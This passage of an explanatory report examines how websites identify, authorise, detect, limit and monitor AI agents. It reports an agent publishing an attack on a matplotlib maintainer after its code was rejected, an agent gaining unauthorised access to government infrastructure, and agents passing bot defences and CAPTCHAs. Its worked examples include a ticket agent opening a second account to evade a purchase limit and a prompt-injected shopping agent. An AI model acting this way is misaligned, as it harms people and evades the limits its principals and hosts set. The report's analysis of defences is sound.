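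*AICID* (2026) proposes an identification number for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each agent's record would list its name and type, model and version, human operator, and the papers, datasets and software it has worked on. A journal could request the number when it receives a paper and look up the record.

The record is easy to read but doesn't prove that an agent owns the number it quotes. Chan and colleagues found this weakness in ORCID, the numbering system for human researchers. A registry could add a public key to each record and ask the agent to sign with the matching private key. Records can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document.

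A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), tries to combine the two approaches. It defines a file in which an operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and public keys. Sites could use lists of such operators instead of finding them one by one. But each operator writes its own card, so a site that trusted the stated purpose would be relying on disclosure, not certification.

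Naming systems mostly help people and other agents find an agent. *SoulAuth* describes the Agent Name Service as a way to register agents, renew their registrations and look them up by what they can do. A café's agent might use it to find a supplier's agent that accepts orders. But a host is usually dealing with an agent that has already arrived, and wants to know who sent it. A name helps with that only if the agent can prove the name is its own.

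### Whether identification favours large operators

Chan and colleagues warned that people who run their own agents might be locked out of services or have to use a company's agent instead. Hosts may reward identified agents, as Shopify reportedly does with higher rate limits. OpenAI's signature is immediately useful because every host has heard of OpenAI. A two-person company can produce an equally valid signature, but few hosts will know its name, so customers will gradually move to the larger operator. Identification also makes discrimination easier, since a shop with its own agent could slow down every rival that signs honestly.

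Signing itself needn't be expensive. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automated issuing the certificates websites use for secure connections, and suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. With Web Bot Auth, anyone who controls a suitable web address can publish a key without approval.

Hosts also discriminate without signatures, often more crudely. A small operator that rents space in a data centre may inherit the bad reputation of whoever used its network address before. A signature at least lets it build its own record. Chan and colleagues would also limit ID requirements mainly to large payments and contact with people. For other activities, a host could slow down agents without IDs but still let them in.

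These replies address the cost of signing well, but they are much weaker on the problem of getting recognised. Web Bot Auth lets each site decide whom to trust, and a site that sees ten thousand unfamiliar addresses will probably admit the few names it knows. Certification might help small operators that can afford it. Discrimination against rivals is a matter for law, and Warner's bill would address part of it by forbidding large platforms to favour their own agents.

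Small operators may also give up more privacy. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify a particular person. Customers of ChatGPT Agent get this protection because OpenAI signs for all of them. Someone who runs an open-source agent and signs from her own domain is the only person behind her key, so every shop and forum she visits could recognise her and compare records. She could keep changing her domain, but then she would lose the good reputation that made signing worthwhile. A pseudonymous link to a principal might avoid this problem, because it lets a host reach the person responsible without learning her name.

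## Linking an agent to a responsible person

A signed request can identify the company that runs an agent without identifying the customer who sent the agent. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. Businesses know Ezra and have no complaint about her. But when someone disputes a purchase, a shop that dealt only with Ezra can't prove which client authorised it. When a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through her, it can stop him only by banning Ezra, which locks out the other three.

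Websites have traditionally built trust in a customer by recognising the same device, network address and browser on each visit. A popular cloud agent may have millions of users, and they can all look identical to a site. To treat them separately, the site needs to know which visits are made for the same user and what that user has authorised, but not necessarily the user's name.

### Delegation credentials

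*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users give their agents delegation credentials, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do for the person who issued them. A site that receives a credential should be able to check that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted the action. The credential contains an identifier for the agent, its properties, its permissions and their limits, some information about the user, and signatures that expose any tampering. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people already use when they let an app read their calendar or when they log in to one site with an account from another.

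If the credential includes a £200 spending limit, the booking site can refuse a payment of £250 regardless of what instructions the agent is following. A limit that the user types into the prompt holds only while the agent follows it, and a planted instruction on a web page might override it.

A credential can also list what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary login details. The portal treats the agent as if it could do everything the doctor can, and gives it records that include a specialist's video. The agent can process only text, so its diagnosis ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the diagnosis. If a credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

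Permission also has to end. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank says every grant of authority should record who grants it and for whom, who will act, which acts they may perform, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force, and whether the actor may pass it on. She also recommends giving agents their own time-limited credentials and never a citizen's login.

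Revoking a grant means cancelling it before it expires. How quickly this works depends on how the site checks the grant, and Eichholtzer describes three ways:

1. The site keeps the record itself. It can delete the record at once, but a user who has authorised an agent at twenty sites must cancel at all twenty.
2. The site asks an outside source each time, as Finnish services do through a system called Suomi.fi e-Authorizations. The user cancels once and every site sees the change, but the source must be online and could log every check.
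3. The agent carries a signed credential, which the site can check even without an internet connection. The site then has no way of knowing that the user cancelled it an hour ago. The usual remedies are to publish a list of cancelled credentials or to make each one expire within minutes and renew it only while the user's permission stands.

Governments have built only some of the systems needed to link an agent to a responsible person. Eichholtzer rated existing public systems as strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. She described checks on whether an agent has the authority to take a specific action as still "to be built".

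Cloudflare and its partner, Tools for Humanity, doubt that narrow permissions will be enough. Agents typically ask for broad permissions and get them, and consumers may prefer an agent with no limits to one that keeps stopping.

### Buying the tickets with a credential

Suppose the user who wanted four concert tickets had given her agent a credential allowing it to buy up to four tickets for that concert, for at most £300 in total, until midnight. The agent buys two and reaches the site's limit. Her permission to buy four doesn't change that limit, because a credential records what the principal allows, and the host has its own rules.

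When the agent tries to open a second account, the site can see that the credential doesn't mention opening accounts. The site can then refuse the registration or ask the user to approve it. Even if the site allows the registration, both accounts carry credentials linked to the same person, so it can count all the tickets against one limit.

The count is only as reliable as the link between the agent and a person. South and colleagues require a cryptographic link between the credential and the digital identity of whoever granted it, but they would accept an email account as that identity. An agent that can open a second ticket account can probably also open a second email account.

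The agent might also hand part of the job to another agent, such as one that handles payments. In a well-designed chain, the first agent issues a second credential that refers back to the user's original one and grants no more authority than the first agent has. For example, the payment agent might be allowed to spend £150 before midnight, but not £400 if that exceeds the first agent's limit. The site follows the chain back to the user, and if she cancels the original credential, those derived from it stop working.

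Limits on each credential don't automatically limit the total. If the first agent lets two helpers buy up to four tickets each, each helper is within the user's limit, but together they can buy eight. Somebody has to keep a shared count, as the two copies of the café owner's agent needed a shared budget.

Chains are harder still when they cross between organisations. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bob has permission to read a file on Alice's machine and wants to pass that permission to Carol, who uses a third machine. This causes trouble if Bob's and Carol's machines don't recognise each other's users. The foundation expects far more difficulty with AI agents, partly because they are less stable than people and their accounts.

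Agents may also need to check each other's credentials. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends a claim to an insurer's agent. An impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and an insurer worried about impostors might reject genuine claims.

### A number plate for agents

A basic delegation credential gives the site some information about the user. In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies designed a system that would usually hide who the user is. They met at a workshop hosted by Gillian Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hadfield and colleagues say the system relies on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, or PPIDs. A pseudonymous identifier is a label that stands in for the person's name. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each site receives a different label for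 the same person, so two sites can't combine their records by matching labels.

An agent gets its PPID by registering with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a principal who is legally responsible for it. The registry also holds a profile of the agent that lists its underlying models and their evaluations, its provider and principal, what the agent may do and who approved it, and sometimes its goals.

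A site can then choose how much to check. A shop selling a £10 book might ignore identity or only confirm that the PPID exists. A bank might ask for proof of authorisation, or for the principal's name, before letting an agent transfer a large sum. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it through due process of law if the agent caused harm.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a number plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets others trace the car. The comparison leaves out the laws that require drivers to display plates and restrict who can look up a name. Hadfield and colleagues say their system needs no new legislation and could start with voluntary adoption by industry. A fraudster has no reason to register voluntarily, so the system would constrain them only at sites that turn unregistered agents away.

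The proposal is also unclear about how strong a reason someone would need to learn who is responsible for an agent. One passage has sites trace agents by asking the registry "as necessary", while another reserves escrowed data for legal proceedings. A shop with a disputed £40 order might get a name under the looser standard, but under the stricter one it would have to go to court, which would cost more than the order.

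On the ticket site, a user with two registered agents might appear to be two customers, because PPIDs belong to agents. The registry could solve this by confirming that two PPIDs lead to the same principal without revealing who it is. PPIDs also protect people who have behaved badly, since a fraudster banned by one shop can go to another under an unfamiliar PPID.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduced another approach, Trusted Agent Delegation, on 5 November. It is a joint proposal with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity credential World ID. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the framework rests on an "Intermediation Principle", under which a site and its user should keep the same business relationship and security duties when an agent acts between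 them as they would have without it.

The framework has four tiers of user identification, and a site can require a higher tier for riskier actions. These tiers would change what the bank could do about Ezra's client and what the ticket site could detect.

| Tier | What the site receives | What the bank can do | What the ticket site can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Ban Ezra | Only which agent is visiting |
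| Session | A label for one agent instance's session | End that session, though the client can start another | Two purchases in one session |
| Account | A stable label from the operator or a third party | Block the client whenever he sends Ezra | Two accounts opened through one operator |
| Unique | A third-party identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Block the client even if he hires another assistant | Two accounts opened through different operators |

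The labels are useful only if somebody acts on them. When a site reports an abusive user, the agent's operator must deal with that user so that the site doesn't have to block the agent's other users, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to make operators show that they do this before it verifies them. Some of its customers can already block a single account used through an agent, by applying a rule to a scrambled version of the user ID.

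This remedy is quicker than a request to a registry and suits password guessing and spam. It is less useful to a victim who wants compensation, because the operator can remove an abusive user without telling the victim who it was. The two designs also differ on tracking, since a PPID is meant to keep a person's records at different sites separate, whereas an identifier in the "unique" tier follows the person everywhere.

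The framework covers agents that run on remote machines, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Cloudflare's post treats agents on the user's own machine separately, although hosts find these hardest to distinguish from the customer. The coalition behind the framework hadn't named its members when Rijo wrote, and Cloudflare gave no timetable.

Both companies would benefit commercially. Cloudflare offers bot management and has announced wallets for agents, a gateway that charges for access to the sites it protects, and optional names that show a merchant which account an agent acts for, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. All of these become more valuable if sites expect agents to identify their users.

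Cloudflare also decides which agents to list as verified. Its directory has more than 800 entries, and about 50 more operators apply each week. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes the programme as quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web because operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic.

Tools for Humanity offers World ID as a credential for the "unique" tier and plans to adapt its agent software to the framework. Its co-founder, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, whose agents add to the demand for such credentials. Ezra's problem is still real, and sites could use government IDs instead. But these business ties are a good reason to ask, whenever a site requires the "unique" tier, whether the "account" tier would be enough.

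### Proving that one human stands behind an agent

World ID is a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person, different from every other holder, without revealing who they are. South and colleagues suggest combining such credentials with delegation so that online spaces meant for humans could admit agents acting for verified people.

For the strongest version of World ID, a device called the Orb scans the user's iris and turns the scan into an encrypted code. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Users can delegate their World ID to AI agents with a toolkit called AgentKit. One person can use many agents, but a site can recognise that the same person is using them and count them as one, according to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human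 Identity Verification to AI Agents*.

AgentKit works with x402, a payment system developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare. A site can ask an agent for a small payment, proof that a human is behind it, or both. Payment alone doesn't show how many people are behind a group of agents, since a ticket reseller with 500 agents can easily pay 500 small fees. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports that World, the project behind World ID, cites Moltbook as an example, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote tokens.

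This suits the ticket limit well. The user's second account would bring her no extra tickets, and the reseller's 500 agents would get two tickets in total instead of 1,000. The reseller could still pay other people to lend their World IDs, but recruiting 499 people is much harder than opening 499 accounts.

A personhood credential is less useful once something has gone wrong. Proof that a unique human is behind an agent doesn't give the site a name to bill or sue, or show that the person agreed to a particular purchase. The site can block the person, but it needs a delegation credential to check the purchase. In The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*, Sada compares AgentKit to a power of attorney, but a power of attorney names the person and usually lists what the representative may do.

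Twenty million people, about one in 400 worldwide, have had the iris scan, so a ticket site that required it today would turn away nearly all its customers.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name, and he had no way to reach whoever was behind it. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and had submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib through a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun (Willison, 2026). It published the post after Shambaugh closed the submission.

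Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers extra work. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer preparing it than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, but withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated them. In his first post, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh had already worried about how another agent searching for his name would interpret the attack.

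When Shambaugh wrote his second post, nobody had claimed the agent, and he complained of "zero traceability". A later post is titled *The Operator Came Forward*. Shambaugh was lucky, but other victims can't count on an operator volunteering.

Shambaugh considered two explanations for the agent's attack on him. Somebody might have told the agent to attack him, either directly or through SOUL.md, its personality file. Or the agent, which can edit that file, might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful. Shambaugh thinks the distinction makes little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people either way. But it would matter a lot in deciding how much to blame the operator, and the operator's instructions and logs would be the best evidence of which explanation is right.

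A delegation credential might have shown matplotlib that a person had authorised the agent to submit code, but it would not have stopped the blog post unless the blog's host had also checked credentials. Trusted Agent Delegation would have helped little because it involves reporting the user to the operator, and OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where the two are often the same person. GitHub could have used World ID to keep the user from returning under a new name, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to ask for a correction.

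The workshop's registry would fit the case best if GitHub or the blog's host had required a PPID. Shambaugh could have asked the registry who was responsible, and gone to court if it refused. He would then have had to show that the post caused enough harm to justify revealing the person's name, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. The registry could instead forward complaints without identifying anyone. That would be enough when an operator hasn't noticed what the agent is doing.

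### For and against anonymity

Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism, law and public debate all rest on the assumption that someone can trace an action to an individual. Security logs rest on a similar assumption, that an identifiable human is behind each action, according to participants at a 2025 workshop, who warned of a "traceability crisis" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, 2025). People have always been able to publish anonymous attacks, but each one took some of their own time. With an agent, an attack takes much less of a person's time, so the case for tracing agents is stronger than the case for unmasking people who write for themselves.

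One objection to linking an agent to a person is that the agent's errands can reveal a lot about them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) contrasts visiting several airline websites with sending an agent to find a flight. The agent's instructions might include a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview that the traveller's employer mustn't find out about. She worries that identifiers meant to build trust in agents could let companies connect a person's errands across many services.

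Like Pattison and colleagues, Flanagan thinks a site can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. This view is convincing for a hotel booking, where the hotel mostly needs to know that the booking is genuine and that somebody will pay. Such a check wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, whose complaint had nothing to do with whether the agent was authorised.

Identification also excludes people. Some have no accepted ID, and others won't let a company scan their eyes. A disabled person who relies on an agent to use a website may have no practical alternative if the site demands an ID or an eye scan. In a European survey by Signicat, only 15% of 4,050 consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity. Cloudflare says declaring an identity through its new names will be optional for agents, but that businesses can insist on one. If most shops do, agents will soon have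 to declare an identity in practice.

A registry also creates a danger by storing in one place the links between agents and people that nobody else is supposed to have. Hadfield and colleagues identify centralised registries as a privacy risk. If a thief copied one, people could replace their identifiers, but they couldn't take back what the thief had learned, such as that their agent had contacted a bankruptcy lawyer. Keeping names at the registry and activity records at the sites would help, because a thief would need both to connect a person to their agent's activity.

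That separation weakens if sites contact the registry at every visit, because the registry can log where each agent goes. Signed credentials that sites check for themselves avoid this, but revoking them takes longer. For ordinary shopping, a credential that expires within minutes seems the better choice, since a stolen one soon becomes useless and no central body learns where people shop. Contacting a registry is easier to justify for a large bank transfer.

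Hadfield and colleagues would likewise vary the requirements, with stricter ones for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. This protects most everyday uses of agents from surveillance, but it relies on site operators knowing in advance which actions are risky. Almost anyone would rank submitting a small code improvement among the least risky, so MJ Rathbun could probably have submitted its code without an identifier.

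## Agents that do not declare themselves

An identifier helps only when an agent presents one. An undeclared agent may look to the host like an ordinary human user. Agents stay undeclared for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Some agents have no means to declare themselves. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop may not have a web address for publishing a signing key, and an ordinary registration form has no box for "I am an agent". Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* describes a related gap. If a business has a connector, a purpose-built link to its systems, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots use it. Otherwise they open the business's website in a browser, and the site's analytics will most likely count the visit as the customer's own.

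Other agents hide because hosts block them. Their operators could identify them but expect hosts to refuse them access, as with Perplexity's Comet browser on Amazon. Hiding can also protect the user. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), an attacker who recognises the model behind an agent can tailor an attack to that model's weaknesses.

People also hide agents to deceive others, as a ticket reseller does by running agents under invented names. They would keep these agents hidden even if every site welcomed agents.

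An agent may also have no living or traceable principal. If a man sets up an agent to sell his photographs online and then dies, the agent can keep answering customers for as long as his bank card pays for the server. Hadfield and colleagues also consider attackers who cover their tracks and AI systems that never had a human principal. A declaration would do little good in these cases because the host would have nobody to contact.

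### Why banning declared agents backfires

An online shop that refuses every declared agent prevents users of those agents from buying anything, but agents that don't identify themselves can often still get in. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested seven agents on their own site with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots turned on. The controls fully blocked only Meta's Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may block more agents.

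Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop each month and 600 of them declare themselves. The shop then bans declared agents, and 200 of the 600 stay away while 400 come back undeclared. The shop now has 800 agents, all undeclared, up from 400 undeclared agents before the ban. It can no longer give each operator its own request limit or tell whose agents are causing trouble.

Some operators obey a ban rather than hide their agents. A large company, for example, may fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. A host with good reason to ban agents, such as a university running an exam, still needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on honesty, such as a supervised exam room. A shop that mainly wants to know who is visiting would do better to reward operators for declaring their agents, for example by giving those agents fewer CAPTCHAs.

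### How hosts detect agents

A host can check a visitor's network address, browser fingerprint, and way of typing and scrolling. It can also check the list of supported encryption methods that the browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection, since this list differs between programs. A host can also set a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or make the visitor's computer do a calculation that takes little computing time for one page but a lot for thousands.

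These signals are weaker against agents than against older bots, especially when an agent works in the user's own browser. Language models can solve many of the puzzles that stopped simpler programs. Fayolle and colleagues tested a range of defences on their test sites, including two combinations of several defences. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past all of them when running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

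Reputation can also mislead a host. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let through basic scraping tools that identified themselves by name. Fayolle and colleagues think it did so because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation.

Behaviour is harder to disguise for now, but developers may make agents type and scroll more like people. People also vary, and someone who uses dictation software or a password manager may fill in a whole field at once, as several agents do.

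### Recent results

Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish human visits from automated ones and to identify the tool behind each automated visit. They used 1,370 visits by agents, older automation tools and people as training data.

| What the classifier could see | Visits it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption methods | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
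| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

Cloud agents were generally the easiest to recognise. Agents with a "stealth" mode were sometimes easier to spot with it on, because their disguises were inconsistent. But all the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, so the study can't show how often the classifier would mistake members of the public for agents.

Wang and colleagues had a broader human sample of 56 students using their own computers. Their classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.82 from browser details alone and 0.999 from behaviour alone. F1 falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

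The score from behaviour alone fell sharply on unfamiliar tasks, to 0.63 when the researchers trained the classifier on shopping and forum posts and tested it on flight bookings. Adding browser details brought it back up to 0.97. Even with both kinds of evidence, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to perform at its best, whereas many people log in within seconds.

Both classifiers' task was also easier than a real host's, because it only involved choosing from a fixed list of visitors included in the training data. An agent that isn't on the list might pass as a person. Several of the tools Fayolle and colleagues tested changed noticeably during the four-month study, so a host would have to keep retraining its detector.

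Hosts can miss even serious intrusions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal at Services Australia, a government agency. McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that the agency learned of this only in September, when OpenAI told it. McMullen runs an identity company that would benefit if governments demanded stronger checks.

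### What an automatic ban would do

A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of agents and wrongly flag 2% of people. The number of people it flags by mistake depends mostly on how many people log in, so the rarer agents are, the less likely a flag is to be correct.

| Among 10,000 logins | 5% are agents | 1% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 100 |
| Agents flagged | 475 | 95 |
| People wrongly flagged | 190 | 198 |
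| Share of flags that are correct | 71% | 32% |

If 1% of users are agents, an automatic ban would shut out 198 people to stop 95 agents. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one person in 900 for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. The 1% case may be closer to what most sites face, since agentic browsers made up less than 1% of even the AI traffic DataDome recorded in September.

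If the errors fell at random, the detector would wrongly flag about two in three weekly visitors at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who use unusual browsers or assistive software. A ban would lock these customers out for good, and they might have trouble finding out why.

A flag is more useful as a reason for a small extra check than as a reason for a ban. If the site asked all 293 flagged visitors for a 30-second confirmation before a payment, it would take the 198 people among them about 100 minutes in total, and none would lose an account. The check would also let through agents doing legitimate tasks.

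### Limits on the action

A host can also control what a visitor does without deciding who or what the visitor is. Tom Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends this to public services and established businesses in *Know Your Agent*. He argues that a service shouldn't rely on detecting agents, and should treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person clicked the button.

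Under his proposal, a service checks any evidence an agent provides of who runs it and what its user allowed, and keeps a record. For important actions, the service also caps spending, asks the person to confirm again, issues a receipt and provides a way to undo the result. These safeguards don't depend on detecting the agent, so they also work when it provides no evidence.

One of his diagrams includes the rule "No signature, no entry". This can work on a channel built for agents, but on an ordinary website it would turn away nearly every human customer too.

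Suppose a web page tricks a shopping agent into ordering £900 of headphones for a stranger. The shop allows only £200 of orders a day without confirmation, so it asks the user, who refuses. The agent then tries orders of £50, and the cap stops it after four. Each order produces a receipt, which the user might read that evening. If the shop also holds orders to new addresses for 24 hours, the user can still cancel all four before anything ships.

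The confirmation has to reach the person. If the shop emails a link and the agent can read the user's inbox, the agent might approve its own order. This is realistic, since OpenAI says dots can connect to over 4,000 apps. A prompt on the user's phone that requires a fingerprint would be safer. People who get too many prompts may approve them without reading, so Loosemore keeps them for unusual or irreversible actions.

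### Purchases, votes and public comments

These limits work well for purchases, because a shop can put a price on the possible loss and refund a mistake. Loosemore points to early payment schemes that combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. He doesn't know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints.

Even for purchases, the limits mostly protect users from their own agents. A ticket reseller with 500 accounts can stay under the cap on each one and confirm every order. The same problem arises with any user who intends to deceive. Tsipursky's *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts* says that in October OpenAI reported an influence operation that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. People ran the operation and used AI to refine the articles and pitches.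 If an outlet had asked one of these journalists to confirm an article, the people running the operation would have confirmed it.

Undeclared agents are harder to handle in votes. A housing association can limit its online election to one vote per member if it has a reliable list of members. It can also ask each member to confirm their choice and let them change it until the poll closes. Any receipt should confirm only that the vote arrived, because a receipt showing how someone voted would let a bully or a vote buyer check up on them. After the count, the association can't remove one mistaken vote from a secret ballot, and holding every vote for a day would only move the deadline. Even with these limits, the association can't tell whether a member made the decision or left it to an agent. An open poll without a list of voters is weaker still, because one person can register many times unless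 the site requires something like a personhood credential.

The approach works worst for public comments, because the harm usually comes from the total number. Suppose a city asks for views on a new bus lane and gets 50,000 comments instead of 500. A spending cap wouldn't help, because commenting is free. A limit of one comment per resident requires proof of residence, which would discourage some people from commenting. Asking residents to confirm their comments could show that they approved them, but 50,000 residents may have done so. The city can delete fake comments later, but its staff will already have spent time reading them.

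There is already some evidence of this pressure. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The objectors were people using AI, and many of their objections may have been justified. In an earlier article for Computer Weekly, Loosemore wrote of an "imminent explosion in demand". He is more cautious in his briefing, where he says that flooding by autonomous agents hasn't begun. He also accepts that his proposal won't solve the whole problem, and that organisations need better ways to handle large numbers of AI-assisted submissions. The city could group similar comments and judge the arguments in them, so that sending the same comment 10,000 times would gain nothing.

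### Cutting off money and computing power

Receipts and confirmation prompts are useless when an agent has no principal to read them, but the agent still needs a computer to run on and usually money to pay for it. The dead man's photograph business depends on a bank, a hosting company and probably a firm that charges for each use of its AI model. Any of the three could stop the agent without knowing what it was trying to do. The bank may do so unintentionally when it closes his account.

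Hadfield and colleagues suggest using such dependencies deliberately, for example through the stricter identity checks they propose for bank accounts and AI chips. Payment firms could also check that an agent meets certain rules before it transacts, restrict the kinds of payment it can make, and agree on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. The aim is partly to stop an agent from building up wealth faster than regulators can react. New payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how agents pay and do little to limit how much they accumulate.

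A payment firm has to find these accounts first, which again risks false flags. The harm is more serious here because someone whose account the firm freezes by mistake may be unable to pay rent. A short hold on a large or unusual transfer would be a safer first response than freezing the whole account.

Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits may push agents from banks towards cryptocurrency. They consider it particularly dangerous because it is easy to start using, has no built-in identity checks, lacks oversight and doesn't allow payments to be reversed.

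They think that extending identity checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to do well. As a better starting point, they suggest that developers train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs them to use it. This could work for models that stay under a developer's control. It offers much less protection against someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing.

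Computing power may be the better control point for large operations, because even an agent with plenty of cryptocurrency must find somebody willing to rent it machines. Large providers could ask for identification from customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing, so a student who needs one chip for an afternoon wouldn't have to provide it. This wouldn't stop an agent that runs a small model on a home computer, breaks into other people's machines or finds a provider that doesn't ask for identification.

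## Making an agent's actions visible

A bank or hosting company can cut off an agent only after somebody notices what it is doing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them.

The "why" in this definition is the user's purpose, such as buying concert tickets. The reason an agent chose one step over another is a matter of interpretability. A complete log might show that the ticket agent reached the limit, opened a second account and bought two more tickets, without showing whether the agent had treated the limit as a rule or as a fault in the website. Conversely, researchers might understand a model's inner workings very well without knowing that 10,000 copies of it are currently buying tickets.

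Chan and colleagues propose making agents' actions visible through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They mostly discuss agents that a company runs for its customers. Everything such an agent reads or does passes through the company's systems. The company can therefore monitor and log it without any new access, but the host of an online space sees only what reaches its own site.

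### Monitoring an agent while it works

A real-time monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen, and can block a step or pause the agent until a person decides. The monitor is usually software and works best with clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool or on sending a card number to a stranger. It can also flag unusual behaviour that breaks no rule.

Some problems can be seen only by watching many agents at once. One agent raising a price is ordinary business, but if several sellers' agents keep changing their prices together, they may be colluding. Chan and colleagues would also flag agents that gain a lot of influence, for example by making large payments or starting many other agents. The operator could then pause the agent until the user confirms, as a bank does with a suspicious card payment.

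Monitoring can work without keeping the data. For example, a messaging app's filter can delete a harmful message at once without storing the conversation. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with abuse monitoring but no lasting logs. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Monitoring this way is less intrusive than keeping a permanent record, although the monitor still reads everything. According to AiNews, OpenAI monitors its own internal coding agents with a system designed to report problems only in narrowly defined ways, to protect privacy.

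Real-time monitoring can catch only problems that are recognisable as they happen. A recruitment agent that slightly favours one group of applicants may do nothing alarming in any single interview. The bias becomes clear only after hundreds of hires, so finding it requires a record of the agent's decisions.

### Keeping a log

An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, such as its instructions, the tools it used and what they returned. It can cover every step or only important ones, such as payments. A fuller log is more useful to an investigator, but it costs more to store and reveals more about the user.

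Logs may need to be kept after an agent stops running, because if a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, an investigator may have to read both agents' logs as one history. The operator and the host should each keep a log, since the operator can record how a site's response affected the agent's next step and the host can record what the agent did to the site.

| Measure | What it records | Who holds the record | How intrusive it is | On the user's own machine |
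|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label, sometimes with details of the agent or user | Operator and host | Low, unless the label follows one user around | The user must add the label |
| Real-time monitoring | Perhaps only the flagged actions | Operator, or the host for its own site | The monitor reads everything but needn't keep it | The user can switch off any local monitor |
| Activity log | Some or all inputs and outputs | Operator, with a partial record at each host | High if detailed and kept for long | The user can edit or delete the local log |

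Someone who runs an agent on a laptop with a commercial model still sends text to the model's supplier at each step, so the supplier can monitor that text. If the model also runs on the laptop, no company sees the whole task.

Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts could admit only agents with certain visibility measures, and that cloud companies could require customers who run agents on a large scale to prove they have such measures. An agent running on a single laptop doesn't need a cloud company, and it can avoid a host's requirement by using ordinary web pages as a person would. The host's own log may then be the only record an outsider can get.

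### A log entry for the second account

When the ticket agent opened its second account, its operator could have recorded the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 October 2026, 12:04:31 UTC |
| Agent | Instance 7F2 |
| Principal | Customer 118 |
| Task | Buy four tickets |
| Site's last response | Order refused, limit of two per person |
| Action | Submitted the registration form at tickets.example |
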